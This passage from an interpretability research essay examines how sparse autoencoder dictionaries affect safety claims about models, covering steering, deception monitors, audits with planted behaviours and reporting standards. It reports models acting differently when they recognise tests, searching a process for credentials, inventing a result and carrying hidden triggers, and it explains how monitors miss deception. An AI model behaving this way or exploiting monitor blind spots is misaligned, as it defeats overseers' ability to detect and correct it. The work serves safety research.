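| A direction affects behaviour | Steering against "fake or suspicious content" increases misbehaviour | One direction to try | Steer with it and with control directions |
| A monitor works | "Strategic manipulation" picks out suspicious transcripts | A feature that is active on the right inputs | Count hits and misses on labelled transcripts |
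| A mechanism has been explained | Features for fake content reduce misbehaviour in tests | The right parts and their effects | Compare explanations from several dictionaries |
| Nothing dangerous is present | No deception feature grew during training | Every relevant feature | Measure how often the method finds planted behaviours |

### A direction that affects behaviour

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to the activation. The result depends on the activation, $d$ and the rest of the network, not on the other atoms in the dictionary or how researchers found $d$. The original experiment is therefore still valid if a stagewise, joint or enlarged dictionary lacks $d$.

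Unlike steering, setting a feature to zero depends on the encoder, because it subtracts $f_i(x)\,d_i$ and the encoder determines $f_i(x)$. In the labrador example, absorption stopped the "dog" feature from firing on labradors. Setting that feature to zero would change nothing on text about labradors, although steering against the "dog" direction would still change the model's activations there. A conclusion based on removing features can therefore differ between dictionaries even when the atom is the same.

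A new dictionary can also change what researchers think a direction represents. Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. Suppose these have directions $e$ and $h$ at right angles, and the atom is $(e+h)/\sqrt2$. Stagewise fitting produced this kind of mixture in the earlier example with two true features. Steering against the atom with strength 1 pushes the activation by 0.71 against each direction. Misbehaviour could then increase only because of the push against $h$, and researchers would wrongly attribute the increase to evaluation awareness. Anthropic considers this explanation unlikely because the contrastive prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour.

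Finding a matching atom in a second dictionary doesn't show that steering with it would have the same effect, so researchers should repeat the steering experiment with the new atom. Two unit-length atoms with a cosine of 0.7 count as a match by the usual rule, but the part of each atom at right angles to the other has a length of 0.71. The part they don't share is about as large as the part they share, and either could cause the original effect.

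Even a clear causal effect can be hard to interpret, because a feature that is active during a harmful action may help to prevent it. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched a running process for login credentials. Anthropic found that steering either towards or against an "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced this behaviour. The model pursued its task by ordinary means when steered against the feature, but more often identified the task as unsafe and refused when steered towards it.

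### A monitor that works

A monitor can raise the right alarms without using the network's true features. Two dictionaries with no atoms in common could support equally good monitors, so after refitting, researchers need to check the monitor's accuracy but not whether the same features come back.

A feature can have a causal effect and still be a poor monitor. Anthropic checked this by giving the tempting scenarios to an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and collecting 1,000 responses. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four features found by comparing snapshots predicted harmful actions only slightly better than chance.

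The Mythos Preview monitor flagged a transcript if any feature's highest activation on it was in the top 1% of a calibration set. With 20 independent features, this rule would flag about 18% of ordinary transcripts. Anthropic therefore used Claude to group the results and remove cases with harmless explanations, such as fiction about deception, before people reviewed the most concerning groups. Reviewing only the flagged transcripts can identify false alarms but can't find episodes the monitor missed.

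Absorption can hide these misses from an accuracy test. Suppose 1% of deceptive transcripts involve forged test results, and a narrow "forged results" feature fires on them instead of the general "deception" feature. A monitor based on the general feature could catch 99% of deceptive transcripts and still miss every forgery. Testing each known kind of deception separately would reveal the problem, and so might a monitor built from another dictionary that divides deception differently.

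### A mechanism that explains behaviour

An explanation divides the cause of a behaviour among several features, and this division can change with the dictionary. Let $B$ be a measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds of a harmful action, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the activation. If the activation changes by a small amount $\Delta x$, then

$$\Delta B \approx g\cdot\Delta x = \sum_i \Delta f_i\,(g\cdot d_i) + g\cdot\Delta r,$$

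where $\Delta f_i$ is the change in feature $i$'s activity and $\Delta r$ is the change in the residual. The total is the same for every dictionary, but the individual terms are not.

In the earlier three-atom example, the vector (1, 0.9) could be written as 1.00 of the first axis plus 0.90 of the second, or as 1.27 of the diagonal plus 0.10 of the first axis. Let $\Delta x$ be a small multiple of this vector, and let $g$ be (1, −1). In units of that multiple, the total effect is 0.1. In the first description, this effect is the sum of two large contributions that nearly cancel, +1.00 and −0.90. In the second, the diagonal has no effect and the first axis contributes 0.1. Both descriptions are exact, but they could lead people to change the model in different ways. Someone using the first might try to remove the feature for the second axis, which contributes −0.90 there but does not appear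 in the other description.

Anthropic argues that misbehaviour in tests probably declined partly because the "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active on them, since steering against the feature increases misbehaviour. This evidence makes it plausible that the feature contributed, but how much it contributed depends on which other features share the effect. Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism, and suggests that evaluation awareness may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

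Comparing snapshots adds another difficulty, because both $g$ and the features' activity can change during training. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed in the later stages of training, so the researchers could not attribute changes in behaviour simply to features becoming more or less active. In some cases they had more success searching the training data for examples that had rewarded similar behaviour.

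A claim about a group of directions may be more robust. If several dictionaries divide the same subspace differently, researchers can change the activation's whole component in that subspace and measure the combined effect. They would learn whether the subspace matters without deciding which atoms describe it correctly.

### Nothing dangerous is present

The comparison of Sonnet 4.5 snapshots found no features related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic rightly warns that this does not rule out strategic deception. A search can miss a feature because a small dictionary leaves it out, a more specific feature has absorbed it, or its activity changed little during training.

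Feature splitting can also push a feature down a ranked list. Suppose the average activity of a broad deception feature rises by 0.6, enough to put it in the top ten. If a larger dictionary replaces it with three narrow features that are equally common and never active together, each rises by only 0.2, and all three may fall outside the top ten. Researchers who read only the top ten would then reach a different conclusion about the same model.

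The dictionary does not capture some information. If an SAE explains 90% of the variance, its typical error is about 32% of a typical activation's distance from the mean. That error could include a direction that affects behaviour.

Anthropic made a smaller claim about absent features in the concealment case. No concerning features were active when Mythos Preview wrote the search that revealed the answer, and the researchers took this as a sign that the mistake was genuine. This is plausible, since the model was debugging an unrelated problem at the time. But the lack of active features is weaker evidence than the later activity of the "strategic manipulation" feature, because another dictionary might contain a relevant feature that this one lacks.

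Training more dictionaries can reveal features that appear in only some runs. If a feature appears in 5% of runs, researchers need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of finding it. But adding seeds will not recover a feature that the training objective always removes, which Dorrell showed can happen with strict hierarchies. Changing the procedure or sparsity rule may help more than adding seeds.

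Researchers can instead plant dangerous behaviours in models and measure how often their method finds them. The best success rate of Sheshadri and colleagues was 58%. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. With a 58% success rate, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5%. With a 99% success rate, it would lower it to about 0.1%. These calculations apply only if real hidden behaviours are as easy to find as the planted ones.

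### Whether unstable features matter for safety

One reply to these concerns is that the features that change between runs are mostly unimportant. The best evidence is an experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which removing unstable features had much less effect than removing stable ones. Stable features were also easier to interpret, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores on an automated test. GPT-5 could identify whether a feature was stable with 88% accuracy from the text of its explanation alone. If unstable features mostly track fragments of words, a feature for a concept as broad as deception should usually be stable.

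The removal experiment, however, averages the damage over ordinary text and over ten random selections of features. If a feature is active on one token in a million and removing it raises the prediction loss on that token by 5, its average effect is 0.000005, which is far too small to notice among thousands of other features. A dangerous feature might well be this rare, and unstable features are already less common than stable ones.

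Prediction loss may also be the wrong measure. A feature that makes a model insert a security flaw into code could change only a few tokens, and those tokens might be about as easy to predict as the correct ones.

A feature isn't harmless just because it responds to spelling. Someone could train a model to misbehave whenever a particular string appears in its input. An SAE might represent this trigger with a feature for a rare string, the kind that often fails to reappear when the SAE is refitted. Paulo and Belrose found many seed-specific features that fire more often than features shared by all their SAEs, so seed dependence isn't confined to rare features.

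The evidence therefore supports ignoring unstable features when explaining most of a model's ordinary behaviour, but not when searching for rare dangers. A better test would remove each unstable feature only on inputs where it is active, then report the largest effects on harmful behaviour as well as the average.

### The case for using any useful decomposition

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations. On this view, researchers use dictionaries to generate hypotheses and other experiments to test them. Another dictionary would have suggested different hypotheses, but that does not matter as long as the hypotheses researchers act on are correct.

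In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, researchers used the SAE to find features for fake content, then ran steering experiments to test whether those features affected behaviour. Waiting for a unique dictionary would have delayed the useful finding that tests may underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. The Mythos Preview monitor also found episodes that people could verify by reading the transcripts.

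Critics can reply that usefulness needs evidence too, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs scored almost as well as trained ones. A large dictionary also has so many features that some will seem to fit almost any story. In *AuditBench*, where the correct answers were known, SAE features did not help much.

SAEs may still be useful for auditing despite that result. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator the strongest features from only 50 generic prompts, so features for a behaviour that appears in special situations may never have been active. They also used an existing SAE, which may have lacked atoms for behaviours added by later training. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a fairly small model, and its guesses did not always improve when tools revealed relevant evidence. Still, people who defend SAEs as practical tools should show that SAEs help in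 tests like this one.

### The case for requiring reproducible features first

The argument for requiring reproducibility is that other people need to check safety claims. If a second team trains its own SAE and doesn't find the feature the claim relies on, it can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or its own SAE divided the activations differently. A developer could also train several dictionaries and report only the one that made its model look safest.

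Even features of a GPT-2 with random weights can get good interpretability scores. Requiring features to be stable across fits would rule out most of these, so interpretability scores do not provide the same protection. Requiring stability also need not make the dictionary much worse, because the SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues built from recurring features remained competitive on standard interpretability tests.

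But reproducible features can still be wrong. Repeated stagewise fits in the two-feature example would find the same directions, none of which would be a true feature. Runs can also agree because they started from the same weights.

Requiring stability could make some safety claims less reliable. In the main GPT-2 experiment, keeping only features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs would remove almost half of the dictionary. This would help researchers who want to publish a short list of dependable features, but it would discard rare features that might matter in a search for hidden dangers. Researchers can sensibly require stability before claiming that a particular feature is part of the model, but when searching for dangers they should keep the unstable features and label them as unstable.

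### The case for probes and other methods

Researchers who already know which concept they want to detect may not need a dictionary. They can collect examples with and without the concept and train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Or they can subtract the average activation on one set from the average on the other. Subtraction uses no random starting weights, so everyone who uses the same model and examples gets the same vector. A standard regularized linear probe also has a single best solution.

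In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, contrastive vectors produced the same kind of effect as SAE features, although each vector came from a single pair of prompts. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with a contrastive vector and an activation verbalizer, and used only contrastive vectors to suppress it.

More recently, Anthropic's researchers have also used other methods for open-ended searches. The analysis of internals in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written explanations, and does not mention SAE features. In one coding session, the model reported that its new strategy had won "in my runs". The written explanations indicated that it was inventing the result. The session had no tool for running code, so the researchers could confirm the result was false.

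Probes can also give misleading results, because they can find a feature that the network has not yet computed. Olah gives the example of an image model with detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and a dog-head detector in the next. A probe on the earlier layer can find a "dog head" direction by combining the parts. Contrastive vectors depend on the choice of examples, much as SAE features depend on the fitting procedure. In Mythos Preview, the vector for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

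Verbalizers are less restrictive, but their descriptions can include made-up details. Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if it appears consistently, especially at several points in a transcript. However, a single verbalizer can repeat the same mistake, so agreement between two trained separately is stronger evidence than consistency within one. Refitting is therefore a useful test for verbalizers too.

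Other ways of examining a model's internals are also not always better than chat. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that steering the target towards honesty lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Steering it towards confession worked better, as did written descriptions of its activations, but neither matched the best prompting tools.

Probes are usually the better choice when the concept is known and good examples exist. Dictionaries are still useful for finding concepts that researchers did not think to test. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers, for example, chose to focus on evaluation awareness partly because comparing snapshots had pointed to it. After finding a candidate concept with a dictionary, researchers can build a probe for it and check whether the two methods agree.

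### What a report should disclose

Readers cannot judge a claim based on dictionary features unless they know how the researchers obtained them. At a minimum, a report should state:

- **Procedure:** whether the researchers fitted the dictionary in stages, jointly or by enlarging an older one, which atoms they froze, and which sparsity rule they used.
- **Size and fit:** the number of atoms, the share that are dead, L0, explained variance, and the layer and data used for training.
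- **Seeds:** the number of independent runs and whether they shared starting weights.
- **Selection:** how many features the researchers examined, how they chose the ones they report, and who or what wrote the labels.
- **Refitting:** which findings they tested again with a new dictionary, and what happened.

The Sonnet 4.5 report meets some of these standards. Anthropic names the layer, marks which feature labels people wrote, and admits that the researchers tuned the steering strengths informally. The account of the audit omits the dictionary's size, its L0 and the number of seeds, and reports no refit. One feature is numbered 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably contained more than a million atoms.

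To test whether a finding survives refitting, researchers should repeat the whole analysis instead of only looking for a matching feature in the new dictionary. For Sonnet 4.5, they would train a new SAE, rank its features by how much they changed between snapshots, and choose which ones to steer without consulting the original list. If features for fake content appeared again and steering them had the same effect, both the discovery and the causal claim would survive. If different features appeared but steering against the original direction still changed behaviour, only the causal claim would survive.

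The refits should include at least one other fitting procedure as well as new seeds. No one has published a study that directly compares the atoms from stagewise and joint fitting, so researchers can't assume that a finding from one will carry over to the other. If a finding reappears in five out of five independent refits, we can be 95% confident only that it would reappear in more than 55% of such refits. Ten out of ten raises this figure to 74%.

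If refitting a million-atom dictionary several times is too expensive, researchers could refit smaller dictionaries and limit their claims to what those tests support. For a claim about a single direction, they could publish the vector, the layer and the steering strength, so that anyone with access to the model's activations could repeat the experiment without training an SAE. For a claim that nothing dangerous is present, they should also report how often the same method found behaviours they had planted.
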